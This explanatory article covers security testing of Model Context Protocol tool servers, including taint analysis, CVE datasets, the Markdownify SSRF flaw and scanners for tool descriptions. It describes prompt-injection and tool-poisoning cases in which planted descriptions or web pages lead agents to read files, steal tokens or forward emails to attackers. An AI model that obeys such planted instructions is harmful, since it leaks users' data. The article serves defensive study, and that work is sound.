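# Detecting Vulnerabilities in the Tools That Language Models Call

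## Tool calls and the flaws that can arise in them

A large language model produces text, so it needs tools to read a file, query a database or send an email. Tools are software functions that the model can ask to have run. The model reads a short description of each tool and writes a request that names one and fills in its arguments. Ordinary software then carries out the request. A vulnerability in a tool is a weakness that lets an attacker use tool calls against the user, for instance by getting the software to run a command that nobody intended. Many such weaknesses are familiar programming mistakes. Some have no close counterpart in older software, because the weak point is plain English that the model reads and may follow.

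Most public research on the subject concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools that Anthropic published in November 2024. A program that offers tools over MCP is called an MCP server. The orchestrator is the software that shows the model the available tools, reads its tool calls and has them run. MCP documents divide it into a "host", the application that the user sees, and a "client", the connector inside it. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) counted 21,643 servers in the protocol's public registry in August 2026. Anyone can publish there, and a server that a user installs runs with that user's credentials and file access.

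### One call from start to finish

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the tools section of the official specification, uses a weather tool as its example. The orchestrator first requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns metadata for each one: a name (here `get_weather`), a one-line description, and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the tool's arguments and their types. The weather tool's schema has one required argument, a string called `location`.

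The orchestrator adds the metadata and the user's request to the model's context, the text that the model reads before it responds. If the user asks about the weather in New York, the model picks `get_weather` and writes "New York" as the argument. The orchestrator sends both to the server in a call message, perhaps after asking the user to confirm. Code on the server processes the string however its author programmed it to, then returns a line or two of text with the temperature and sky conditions. The orchestrator adds that text to the context, and the model either answers the user or makes another call. If an argument has the wrong format, the server's error message normally goes back to the model so that it can try again. Error messages are therefore another kind of outside text that the model reads.

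In the version of the protocol released on 28 July 2026, the maintainers removed the opening handshake and the session that followed it, so each request now stands alone, and they added a hint to tool lists about how long an orchestrator may cache them (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Older accounts of MCP begin with the handshake, but the order of listing, choosing, calling and returning is the same in both versions.

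Registering a tool gives the model the tool's metadata but nothing about its implementation, as Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. The code behind `get_weather` might send "New York" to a weather service, paste it into a shell command, or log the user's location. These three tools look identical to the model. The user may see even less. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven MCP clients and found approval dialogs that showed every argument only if the user scrolled sideways.

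The Model Context Protocol also enforces little. A schema that asks for a string accepts any string, including one that an attacker wrote. According to *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the specification standardises the format of a call but does not enforce limits on privilege or agreement between what a tool advertises and what its code does. The specification says that servers must validate all tool inputs, control access and sanitise outputs, and that clients should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and check results before the model reads them. Nothing in the messages shows whether anyone has done so, and the maintainers concede in the official overview that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles. The specification also gives no test for whether a server has met its duty to validate inputs. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and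 Wang, 2026) goes further and blames the specification for leaving input validation largely unspecified, which is a little harsh given that the current text requires it.

### The vocabulary of security testing

When a tool reads files from a project folder, the model writes a path and the code opens the file at that path. Security testers call the path argument a source, a place where untrusted data enters the program. The function that opens the file is a sink, a dangerous operation that the data may reach. Between them there should be a sanitiser, code that makes the data safe. In this tool, the sanitiser would work out which file the path really points to and reject anything outside the folder. Taint analysis traces whether data from a source can reach a sink without passing through a sanitiser. If it can, the program has a taint-style vulnerability.

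The type of flaw depends on the sink, the operation that receives the unchecked argument. An unchecked path that reaches a file operation allows path traversal, which is access to files outside the permitted folder. An argument that ends up in a shell command allows command injection, one in a database query allows SQL injection, and one in a language interpreter allows code injection. If the argument determines which network address the server contacts, the result may be server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker uses the server to reach machines that only the server can reach. Shi and colleagues use an SSRF flaw in a server called Markdownify as their running example.

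A tool can still be vulnerable if its sanitiser checks the wrong thing. He and colleagues describe such a flaw in Anthropic's own server for the version-control program Git. An operator could restrict the server to one repository, but before version 2025.12.17 the code did not correctly compare the requested path with that restriction, so a caller could direct the server to other repositories on the same machine. They conclude that a path check must use the same normalised form of the path as the operation that follows it.

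Static analysis examines a program without running it. Its crudest form, pattern matching, can produce many false alarms. In Kraishan's census, a scanner searched the code of 14,353 servers with 31 patterns. Kraishan labelled a sample of the alerts by hand and found that 7 of the 42 for command injection were real. Pattern matching can find a suspicious line, but it can't establish whether the string on that line ever reaches a shell, because that depends on code elsewhere. Static taint analysis instead follows the data through the program. Sun and colleagues treat the parameters of each tool's handler (the function that receives the call) as sources, and a list of shell, network and file functions as sinks. Their analysis raises an alert only if it finds a route from a source to a sink with no recognised sanitiser on it.

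All of this needs the source code, which the operator of a remote server may keep private. Dynamic testing examines a program by running it. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 internet-facing MCP servers in July 2026 by sending them requests and watching the responses, and reported 68 vulnerabilities. Fuzzing is automated dynamic testing in which a program generates many inputs, often using the result of the last run to choose the next, and looks for those that cause misbehaviour.

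A test needs an oracle, which is the rule for deciding whether what it observed is a flaw, and a good oracle for tools is hard to find. A crash is easy to notice, but a successful path traversal looks just like a successful file read. Padilla had to work from side effects. One server took 11.9 seconds to respond to a request aimed at an internal address, against a usual 0.3 seconds, which suggests that it tried to make the connection, though servers can be slow for other reasons. A change in the size of a response revealed an SQL injection. Sun and colleagues have the code, so they can use a better oracle. They monitor the sink functions while the server runs and record whether the attacker's data reaches them. Even then, the oracle has to account for what the tool is for. If a tool exists to run shell commands, a shell command running is no evidence of a flaw, so Sun and colleagues leave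 such tools out of their count.

### Malicious servers, flawed code and hostile content

Which of these methods has a chance depends on who the attacker is and what the attacker controls.

In the first case, the server is malicious. Its operator, or someone who has taken it over, writes whatever metadata, code and results will serve the attack. Huang and colleagues assume this and point out that the server's code may not matter, because the harm starts when the model reads a description as an instruction, before the server has executed anything. An auditor who searches such a server for injection flaws may find none, because the attack doesn't require them.

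A server with an honest author can also be vulnerable if its code passes an argument to a sink without an adequate check. In the threat model of Sun and colleagues, the attacker cannot call the server's functions or alter messages in transit. The attacker controls only some text that the model will process, such as a message or a document, and the model carries the harmful value from that text into a tool call. The model does not always refuse. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 792 malicious prompts built around real vulnerabilities, and 56.61% of the attempts succeeded without any added defence. Newer models may well refuse more often, but a refusal that depends on phrasing is less reliable than a sanitiser. Sometimes the attacker does not need the model at all. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World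 Remote MCP Servers*, found that 40.55% of 7,973 live remote servers exposed their tools with no authentication, a common weakness that ordinary security tools can find.

A server that isn't malicious can still relay hostile content to the model, which is called indirect prompt injection. For example, a stranger can send a calendar invitation with instructions to the model in the event's description, and the calendar server will return that text exactly as stored. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post on tool annotations describes a demonstration of this kind, in which researchers combined a malicious calendar event with a calendar server and a second tool that could execute code on the user's machine. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), a paper on collecting threat intelligence about MCP, lists a real case from 2025 in which crafted content in a GitHub repository let an attacker extract private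 data through the GitHub MCP server. In such cases, the metadata can be accurate and the code can do exactly what its author intended, so a detector that looks only at the server finds nothing wrong. The detector must also follow the content after it leaves the tool.

A single incident can involve more than one of these. For example, an honest server may relay a hostile web page that leads the model to write an argument that exploits flawed code in another server. The distinction still matters when choosing detectors, since a scanner of descriptions will not find the coding error and a code scanner will not find the web page.

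### What a detector has to cover

From the three situations one can derive six classes of flaw.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Where it arises | What a detector must examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned metadata | The name, description or schema hides instructions to the model | Malicious server | The text that the model reads |
| Metadata changed after approval | The tool is no longer the one that the user accepted | Malicious server, or an honest one that has changed hands | Successive versions of the metadata |
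| Description that does not match the code | The tool does something other than its metadata states | Malicious server or careless author | Metadata and code together |
| Unvalidated arguments | Code passes a model-generated argument to a sink | Honest server with flawed code | The code, or the tool's behaviour under test |
| Untrusted results | A result carries instructions to the model | Honest server relaying hostile content, or malicious server | Results on their way to the model |
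| Dangerous combination of tools | Tools that are harmless alone can leak data or do damage together | Any mixture of servers | All the tools in a session |

Published taxonomies use much finer categories. Huang and colleagues list 57 threats, but some of these are in components such as authorisation servers and external data stores, where the flaws have less to do with tool calls.

Poisoned metadata, usually called tool poisoning, works because orchestrators tend to pass a server's metadata to the model unchanged. The specification does not require them to inspect it, and five of the seven clients that Huang and colleagues tested had no static check on it.

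Inspecting a tool's metadata at installation is not enough, because the metadata can change later. Security researchers call a malicious change of this kind a rug pull. The operator offers a harmless tool, waits for the user's approval, then alters it. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for more secure tool definitions, explains that this tends to go unnoticed because orchestrators often tie approval to a tool's name and typically do not fetch and verify the full definition again before each call. A change that leaves the name alone therefore triggers no new request for consent. MCP recommends but does not require that servers notify subscribed orchestrators when a tool list changes, and an attacker would not send the notification.

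Researchers can measure how often servers change more easily than how often they change for the worse. Of the 8,900 registry servers with more than one published version, Kraishan found that 51.1% had changed their advertised description, packages or network endpoints between versions. For 40.6% the change was silent, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination behind them changed, and 370 servers had moved their remote endpoint to a different host under the same registry name. Most of this is probably ordinary maintenance. Rewriting a description for clarity counts as a silent change, and switching hosting providers may too. Changes are so common that an alarm on every one would go off constantly. The figures also exclude changes to tool definitions, which matter most here, because the registry does not store those definitions.

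A mismatch between a tool's description and its code may be deliberate or careless. MCP lets a server attach hints to a tool, including one that marks it as read-only, and an orchestrator may skip the confirmation dialog for a tool marked this way. The MCP maintainers warn in a blog post that a server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files. Orchestrators must therefore treat these hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. Comparing the free-text description with the code is harder than checking a hint, partly because many descriptions are too brief to contradict the code.

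Untrusted tool results are hard to sanitise. A sanitiser can check that a file path has a valid form, but an email that contains a malicious instruction is still the email the user asked to read, and no simple rule separates the instruction from the legitimate content. This is one reason why combinations of tools matter. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. A tool for searching email may be safe in one session and dangerous in another that also includes a web browser. Users routinely mix tools from several servers, so auditing a single server cannot establish that a session is safe.

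### Disclosed vulnerabilities

Two teams have tried to collect the publicly reported vulnerabilities in MCP software. Both started from CVE records, the entries in a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability an identifier.

Shi and colleagues searched the US National Vulnerability Database for "MCP" and found 116 entries as of February 2026. Two of the researchers selected the 35 that directly concerned open-source MCP servers. The team also checked the security advisories and issue reports of 100 popular MCP server projects on GitHub. The advisories duplicated records they already had, but the issues yielded 18 more valid reports, for a total of 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. Of these, 43 (81.13%) were taint-style: 27 command injections, 9 path traversals, 3 cases of SSRF, and 2 each of code injection and SQL injection. The rest were unauthorised access and DNS rebinding, in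 which a malicious web page reaches a server on the user's own machine. Forty of the 53 took effect when the model invoked a tool, and the other 13 when the tool was registered.

The flaws took effort to repair. On average, a fix changed 203.6 lines of code and came 37.3 days after disclosure. Of the 41 fixes that Shi and colleagues examined, 4 left the flaw exploitable.

He et al. published a smaller and stricter dataset. They searched CVE records from January 2025 to February 2026 for "MCP" or the protocol's full name and found 119. Removing duplicate, withdrawn and reserved entries left 108. They then removed entries where "MCP" meant something unrelated in chip packaging, industrial control or healthcare, which left 36. Finally, they dropped 8 records that mentioned the protocol only in passing and 4 with incomplete or unconfirmed information. Of the 24 validated cases, 11 concern servers,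 8 concern clients and 5 concern software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build both. Sixteen of the 24 involve command injection, path traversal or remote code execution.

The two datasets draw on almost the same pool of records with the same cut-off, so adding their totals would count some records twice. Even so, the totals are surprisingly far apart. Shi and colleagues accepted 35 CVE records as server vulnerabilities, while He and colleagues accepted 11. Of the 36 records that passed He and colleagues' first filter, at least 13 concern clients or SDKs, so at most 23 could concern servers. Perhaps Shi and colleagues counted some packages as servers that He and colleagues classified differently. If not, the teams disagree about a dozen or more records. Two reviewers checked 30 of the exclusions in the smaller dataset and upheld them, which counts somewhat in its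 favour.

The datasets agree fairly well on the kind of flaw. Of the 11 server cases that He and colleagues list, 8 are command injection, path traversal or remote code execution, which is fairly close to the share that Shi and colleagues found. He and colleagues describe client and SDK flaws as mostly problems of access control and integration, but their own case list labels 8 of those 13 flaws as command injection or remote code execution. Careless handling of input seems to be common throughout MCP software.

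These counts don't show what share of all tool flaws are taint-style. The CVE system suits errors in a particular version of a program, which a maintainer can fix. Poisoned descriptions are seldom errors of this kind, and hostile calendar events almost never are, so both datasets will understate them. Shi and colleagues also set out to study honest servers, not malicious ones. The counts are out of date as well. Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 code repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown taint-style vulnerabilities. When they published, 67 of these had CVE identifiers, more than either dataset contains.

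## Why general-purpose scanners miss these flaws

Most disclosed flaws in MCP servers are of familiar types, such as command injection and path traversal, which commercial scanners have targeted for decades. These scanners still often miss such flaws inside tools, and they were not designed to detect poisoned tool descriptions. The reasons vary by type of scanner, but a small flaw in the Markdownify server, CVE-2025-5276, illustrates most of them.

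### A tool that fetched any address

Markdownify is a community-built server that converts web pages, PDFs and other files to Markdown, a simple text format. One of its tools, `webpage-to-markdown`, has the description "Convert a webpage to markdown". Its schema has one required argument, a string called `url`. Shi and colleagues show from the source code that the handler originally checked only that this string wasn't empty. It then passed the string to `toMarkdown()`, which fetched whatever was at the address and returned the text. The function would also fetch addresses on the server's own machine or on a company's internal network, which makes this a case of SSRF.

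A researcher at the security company Snyk found the flaw. According to Snyk's *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025), the company told the maintainer on 6 May 2025 and supplied a patch the next day, which the maintainer merged. The patched code accepted only http and https URLs and rejected any host that the function `is_ip_private` recognised as a private address. Shi and colleagues report a user's later comment that this check was minimal and inherited every bypass of the upstream project.

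The commenter was right. In December 2025 a second record, CVE-2025-65512, described two ways around the patch. Certain host names get past `is_ip_private`, and the code follows redirects without checking the new address, so a harmless-looking page can send the server to an internal address. Snyk's December 2025 advisory, *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package*, lists no fixed version.

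Snyk also demonstrated an attack through a model, but on a different Markdownify tool, which read local files without checking the path. Hidden instructions in a web page led an agent running GPT-4o mini to read a file with that tool and send the contents out. Snyk's post doesn't describe running a scanner on Markdownify, so one has to infer from the published code how most kinds of scanner would perform on the web-page tool. Dependency checkers are the exception, because anyone can search their public databases.

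### Dependency checkers

A dependency checker lists the packages a project uses, with their versions, and compares the list with a database of published vulnerabilities. This is fast and requires no analysis of the code, but it can only find vulnerabilities that somebody has already reported.

Markdownify is in these databases. GitLab's *CVE-2025-5276* (2025) is an entry in the advisory database behind the company's dependency scanning, so a project that used Markdownify in June 2025 should have received a warning. The same project would have received no warning in April 2025, although the tool was already fetching any address. The first warnings weren't much help either. According to Snyk's advisory of 28 May 2025, *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package*, the fix was in the main branch but not yet in a published release, so users had no safe version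 to install.

The databases also differ on which versions the flaw affects. GitLab's entry lists every version. The official CVE record lists only versions before 1.0.0, as of the August 2026 update reproduced in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. A checker that relied on this record alone would pass release 1.1.0. Yet Snyk's *mcp-markdownify-server@1.1.0* lists an SSRF flaw in that release, presumably the December bypass. An auditor who sees an upgrade clear the first CVE could easily conclude that the problem is gone.

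CVE records seldom cover poisoned tool descriptions, so a scanner usually has nothing to match them against. If someone else runs the server, the user also has no package list to check.

### Static code analysers

The better general-purpose static analysers do taint analysis, which requires a list of sources. Vendors have built long lists for ordinary web software, with entries such as form fields and query strings, but these may not include tool handlers. An analyser without a model of MCP treats the handler as an internal function and its arguments as values that the program itself supplied. It then has no starting point for a trace and raises no alert, however short the route to the sink.

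In Markdownify, the handler takes the arguments out of the request, runs them through a schema parser and passes the address to `toMarkdown()`, which fetches it. An analyser that treats the request as untrusted should easily detect this very short path, but one that doesn't would probably report nothing. Both are inferences from the code, not scan results. Sun and colleagues wrote custom rules to add the missing sources of untrusted input.

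The patch creates a second difficulty. If the analyser treats `is_ip_private` as a sanitiser, the alert disappears while the bypass remains, but if it doesn't, the alert will stay even after somebody writes a correct check. Static taint analysis can usually establish that a check is present on the data's path, but provides little evidence of whether the check works. The redirect is even harder to analyse, because the forwarding address comes from a remote machine during the request and appears nowhere in the program.

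Analysers also lack information about what an argument is for. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a database query and a web address can both have the type "string" but need different checks. It adds that some rules, such as keeping a path inside a workspace, fall outside any fixed list of sinks. That is slightly overstated, because the path still ends up in a file operation, which is on every such list, but the analyser doesn't know which folder the path must stay in. Often only the tool's description identifies the workspace, and a general analyser doesn't use descriptions as rules.

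It makes no other use of the descriptions either. In the code, a description is a string constant that is never passed to a dangerous function. Markdownify's description is harmless, but if it had contained hidden instructions to the model, the program would have run exactly as before, and a code analyser would very likely have produced the same output.

When an analyser does raise an alert, it gives a file and a line. For some of its queries, GitHub's analyser, CodeQL, can also trace the data's route through the code (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, *MCP-in-SoS*, 2026). But a user who wants to switch off a dangerous tool needs its name, and in Markdownify the line doesn't identify the tool. According to the CVE record, the tools for web pages, Bing searches and YouTube all lead to the flaw. A single handler receives the calls for all three, so even a full trace would begin at the same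 request object each time, and somebody would have to read the handler's code to see which tools reach the fetch.

People can also attribute a flaw to the wrong function. The CVE record places this one in `get()`, but in the code that Snyk published, `toMarkdown()` does the fetching. `get()` reads local files and has a separate flaw with its own CVE number.

### SonarQube and mcp-scan on real servers

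In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a general static analyser and an MCP-specific scanner on real servers. They collected 1,899 open-source servers in March 2025, when the protocol was four months old. To remove toy projects, they dropped servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars. They then ran SonarQube, a widely used analyser that checks code against a large set of rules, on the remaining 583.

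SonarQube reported 277 vulnerabilities in 42 servers, or 7.2% of those scanned. The most common was exposed credentials, in 3.6% of servers. These included keys for OpenAI and Gemini, GitHub tokens and a private key for a Google Cloud account, all of which an attacker could use immediately. The next most common were missing access control (1.4%), errors in the rules on which websites may contact a server (1.2%), poor resource management (1.0%) and weak transport security (0.7%). SonarQube reported no vulnerabilities in the 61 servers that companies maintain for their own products.

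Hasan and colleagues match the findings to entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness, but the entries they name include no command injection, path traversal or SSRF. The only category for input validation covers about one server, and its CWE entry concerns XML files. Yet the three missing types dominate the disclosed cases in the dataset of Shi and colleagues.

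SonarQube may have missed these flaws partly because of the edition used. Hasan and colleagues describe it as open source, and its maker has long reserved taint analysis for the paid editions. If they used the free edition, it could not have traced an argument to a shell, even with rules written for MCP. One could then infer little from their results about the better commercial analysers, though the results would fairly represent the scanners many small projects run.

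Many of the findings were unrelated to tools. Five servers had more than five findings each, and 85% of those findings were in YAML files, which hold deployment settings. All five servers were existing products that had added MCP as an extra feature.

Hasan and colleagues compare their 7.2% with earlier research that found security issues in 46% of Python packages. They think SonarQube is more likely to have missed flaws than MCP servers are to be unusually secure. That is plausible, but the servers were also small, with a median of about 925 lines of code, compared with about 21,000 in the general open-source projects they use as a baseline. Smaller programs offer fewer opportunities for mistakes, so the difference between the two percentages doesn't measure how much SonarQube missed.

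The second scanner, mcp-scan from Invariant Labs, connects to a running server, reads its tool descriptions and checks them for signs of tool poisoning. Each server had to be installed with its dependencies and credentials, so Hasan and colleagues used a random sample of 83 of the 583 servers. The scanner worked on 60 of them. After Hasan and colleagues reported the failures, the maintainers released a corrected version, which scanned 13 more, for a total of 73.

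The scanner flagged potential tool poisoning in four servers, or 5.5% of the sample. With a sample this small, the true rate of flags could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. Hasan and colleagues conclude that tool poisoning is more common than exposed credentials, but four servers are too few to support that, and some of the four may not have been poisoned.

| | SonarQube | mcp-scan |
|---|---|---|
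| What it examines | Source code and configuration files | Tool descriptions from a running server |
| Servers scanned | 583 | 73 of a sample of 83 |
| Servers flagged | 42 (7.2%) | 4 (5.5%) |
| Most common finding | Exposed credentials | Potential tool poisoning (the only class it targeted) |

Hasan and colleagues do not report whether the two scanners flagged any of the same servers. They do report an overlap of three out of eight types of vulnerability, but it is between MCP servers and other kinds of software, such as Python packages. The number of servers flagged by both scanners would not have been very informative. SonarQube flagged 42 servers and the other scanner flagged four, so if the two kinds of flaw were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 0.3 servers, and finding none would be unsurprising.

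Setting up the servers by hand also revealed problems that mcp-scan had not flagged. A server for Apple Notes required access to the entire disk, and a server for the Godot game engine was set to approve sensitive operations automatically. Hasan and colleagues attribute the misses to the scanner's reliance on descriptions. Such a scanner would presumably pass Markdownify's web-page tool too, since its description has nothing wrong with it. Replacing a general scanner with a specialised one may therefore not help an auditor.

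### Web application scanners

A web application scanner tests a running website. It follows links and forms to find places that accept input, sends unusual values to them and inspects the responses. An MCP server has no pages to crawl. It lists its tools only in response to a correctly formed MCP request, so a scanner that doesn't implement the protocol won't find the inputs. Many servers also have no web address. Snyk notes that they usually run on the user's own machine, where the application starts them as local processes and exchanges messages with them directly.

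A common test for SSRF is to submit the address of a machine that the tester controls and wait for the server to contact it. If a scanner ran this test on a live server like Markdownify, the web-page tool would contact the machine, because it is built to fetch web pages. The patched version and a perfectly secure one would do the same, so the test would flag all three. To tell them apart, the tester would have to place a page on an internal address and check whether the tool returns its text, which requires some knowledge of the network. This is again inferred from the code, since Snyk reports no such scan.

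Servers can also have flaws with no counterpart on a website. Padilla describes path traversal through the protocol's cursor, the marker that an orchestrator sends back to get the next part of a long list. A developer may not think of the cursor as input, because a normal orchestrator only returns what the server gave it. Padilla wrote in August 2026 that existing security tools do not test for such flaws. A weekly scan would also miss many servers, because 41.6% of those Padilla had confirmed were gone by the next measurement about 72 hours later.

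Vendors have begun to respond. PortSwigger, which makes the web testing program Burp Suite, now teaches MCP testing in its online academy. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* covers two flaws specific to the protocol: a server may hide a tool from some users without stopping them from calling it, or it may accept a session ID as proof of identity. (The second should become rarer, since the July 2026 version of MCP removed sessions.) The course is useful because it shows testers how to send requests to an MCP server with Burp Suite, but they must still find the flaws themselves rather than rely on an automatic scan.

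*AI Security*, a blog post by Tenable, another scanner company, describes classic web vulnerabilities resurfacing in MCP servers and presents the company's web application scanner as a way to find them. Because Tenable is describing its own product, a buyer should ask how many known flaws the scanner finds when run on vulnerable servers.

### Crash-based fuzzers

Conventional fuzzers detect crashes, memory errors and failed assertions. They have been very successful with software that parses complicated files, where malformed input often directly causes a crash.

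Most random inputs to a tool fail before they can expose a flaw. A call with a missing argument or a number in place of a string fails the schema check. Markdownify's schema accepts any string, but a random string is almost never a valid web address, so the fetch would fail and the call would end in an error. The fuzzer would spend nearly all its time on inputs that the program correctly refuses. It might also report one of those errors as a crash, which would be a false alarm for security purposes.

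Suppose the fuzzer does produce a working internal address, by luck or from a list of examples. The tool fetches the page, converts it and returns the text. Because the call succeeded and nothing crashed, the fuzzer reports no flaw and moves on to the next input.

Ananto and colleagues built their detector on Atheris, a fuzzer that reports crashes. To find these flaws, they had to add inputs that satisfy each tool's schema and new oracles for calls that return normally.

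### Tools that are dangerous by design

All four kinds of scanner have trouble when a tool's legitimate purpose is something they would normally report. On internet-facing servers, Padilla counted 687 instances of tools that offer shell access with no access control. A static analyser can correctly report that such a tool's argument reaches a shell, but the flaw is that anyone can call the tool, which that line of code doesn't show.

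Other tools have a real but narrow limit on what they may run. Snyk found a flaw in aws-mcp-server, which runs commands for Amazon's cloud services. The server checked that a command began with `aws` and that it did not directly call certain critical services, but Snyk used a debugging client to show that a caller could attach a second, unrelated command. Because the server must still launch a program to run Amazon's commands, a rule that reports every program launch would probably give the same alert before and after the repair. The repair took two attempts because the first left some of the vulnerable code in place.

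A tool's vendor and a security company may disagree about whether a behaviour is a flaw. OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* describes three flaws that the company's researchers reported. Two of the reports received CVE numbers. Microsoft rejected the third, which concerned its file-to-Markdown converter MarkItDown, on the grounds that the software was working as intended. No scanner can settle such a disagreement from the code, so someone has to write down what the tool is allowed to do. In the meantime, dependency checkers usually won't flag the behaviour, because without an accepted report they have no entry to match.

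### What general scanners do find

General scanners can still be useful for MCP servers. PortSwigger describes an MCP server as a web API with the same vulnerabilities as any other. This fits Markdownify's flaw, which would be an ordinary SSRF bug if the address came from a web form. The protocol changes where the untrusted value comes from, but the dangerous function is one that analysers already look for.

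Kumar and colleagues provide the best evidence for this side. They examined 222 Python servers with the code analysers CodeQL and Joern, and ran an MCP scanner from Cisco on some of them. They found at least one weakness matching a CWE entry in 191 servers (86.0%). They treated whoever calls the server as untrusted, and wrote their own Joern queries for the top 25 weaknesses on the 2025 CWE list.

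Their figure is twelve times the 7.2% that Hasan and colleagues got from SonarQube. The samples differ, but the choice of analysers and rules probably explains much of the gap. Neither figure measures the share of servers that an attacker could exploit. A match to a CWE entry is only an alert, and many alerts may be harmless, while SonarQube may have missed many flaws. Even so, the contrast is a reason not to give up on static analysis just because one general scanner found little.

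CodeQL and Semgrep, another popular analyser, accept user-written rules, so an auditor can declare tool handlers as sources without waiting for the vendor. Built-in rules change from release to release. Some vendors use "support for MCP" to mean a server that lets a model run their scanner, which is not evidence that the scanner can find flaws in other servers.

An auditor can test whether an analyser treats a tool handler's arguments as untrusted by running its current release on Markdownify's code from before the May 2025 patch. An alert at the line that fetches the address suggests that it does. If there is no alert, either the handler is missing from the analyser's list of sources or the analyser stops tracking the data before it reaches that line, perhaps in the schema parser. A second run on the patched code shows whether the analyser treats `is_ip_private` as a sanitiser, and therefore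 whether it would have missed the December bypass.

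## Checking tool descriptions for planted instructions

Code analysers treat a tool's description as a harmless string. Metadata scanners check the text that the model will read, including each tool's name, description and input schema, for planted instructions. Most of them do little to check the code.

Snyk's *How to Detect Tool Poisoning in MCP Server Security* (2025) uses an example server that looks up JavaScript packages and needs checks of both its code and its tool descriptions. One tool has a short, accurate description, but its code pastes the package name into a shell command, which allows command injection. The other tool handles its argument more safely, but its long description contains instructions for the model to read a settings file, take an access token from it and send the token to an outside address. Snyk ran mcp-scan on the server, which flagged the planted instructions.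 The post shows no alert for the command injection, which doesn't appear in the metadata.

### Collecting the metadata

Invariant Labs released mcp-scan in April 2025. Snyk now maintains it as Agent Scan, and according to Rubinlake's *Agent Scan*, the old package installs the new program.

Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) describes a scanner that searches the user's machine for the configuration files in which applications such as Claude Desktop and Cursor list their MCP servers. The scanner connects to each server and requests the list of tools, as an orchestrator would. It then checks the descriptions, partly with rules on the user's machine and partly by sending tool names and descriptions to Invariant's models. Agent Scan works in much the same way but sends the text to Snyk, so a business with confidential internal tools has to decide whether it can share their descriptions.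 Both versions also have an `inspect` command, which prints the descriptions for a person to read and gives no verdict.

Many servers are programs on the user's own machine, and the scanner has to start them before it can request anything. As Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *When MCP Servers Attack*, any malicious code in a server's start-up routine will run before the scan finishes. Snyk gives the same warning in the documentation for its scanner, Agent Scan. By default, Agent Scan shows the user each command and asks for consent before running it, and Snyk recommends a container or virtual machine for untrusted servers.

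The consent prompt helps only if the command looks suspicious. In November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported on two GitHub servers that supposedly let an AI application check a user's points on cryptocurrency exchanges. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), starting either server installed one program that steals data and another that hijacks the clipboard. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) also reports that the malware launched before the first tool call. In Apiiro's test on Windows, the server fetched its payload about 18 seconds after launch. A scan that kept the server running longer than that would presumably have infected the auditor's computer, regardless of the scanner's rules.

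The documentation for Cisco's open-source *MCP Scanner* describes an offline mode that examines a saved tool list without a live server. Someone still has to obtain the list, but they can do so once, on a machine they are willing to wipe. The scanner also reads a server's general instructions, its "prompts" (reusable templates that a user can select) and its "resources" (data that the application can load). These can reach the model too, so a scan limited to tools would miss any instructions planted in them.

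### Patterns, classifiers and language models as judges

The simplest check is a pattern rule, which searches the text for particular words or forms. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* lists a warning for descriptions with words such as "ignore", "crucial" or "important". Cisco's scanner uses YARA, a rule language from malware analysis, and lets users add their own rules. Pattern rules are fast and always give the same result for the same text, but an attacker can avoid them by choosing other words.

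A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to separate malicious text from harmless text. It can recognise a rewording that no rule covers, provided the wording resembles something in its training data. A language model can also act as a judge, with the scanner asking it whether the description is malicious. Only this third method can take into account what a tool is for. But it is slower and more expensive, its answers can vary from run to run, and the judge has to read text that an attacker may have written to influence a model.

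Designers often combine these methods. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveys several defences, including a separate project called MCP-Guard. MCP-Guard applies patterns first and rejects obvious attacks immediately. A classifier fine-tuned on examples of MCP threats then scores what is left. For uncertain cases, a language model also assesses the text, and the system combines its assessment with the classifier's score. Most text therefore never needs the language model, which takes the most computation. Cisco's scanner has three engines (YARA rules, a language model as judge and Cisco's AI Defense service), which users can run together or separately. The scanner can also analyse source code if it is available.

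Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard relies more on a language model. Zhao and colleagues describe it as an agent-based scanner that inspects a server's configuration files and source code, then produces a report with a security level, a score and a list of vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues, some of whom work at Tencent, present the MCP scanner as part of a larger platform that also tests AI infrastructure and resistance to jailbreaks.

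A scanner can detect some attacks only if it has information about several servers. In *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, Rashidi (2026) built a unit converter whose description tells the model to copy every email to an attacker when it uses a separate, trusted email tool. Anyone who inspected only the email tool would find nothing wrong. Invariant Labs therefore has a rule against descriptions that refer to a tool on another server. It classifies violations as security issues, which are more serious than the warnings it gives for suspicious words.

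### Why honest descriptions set off alerts

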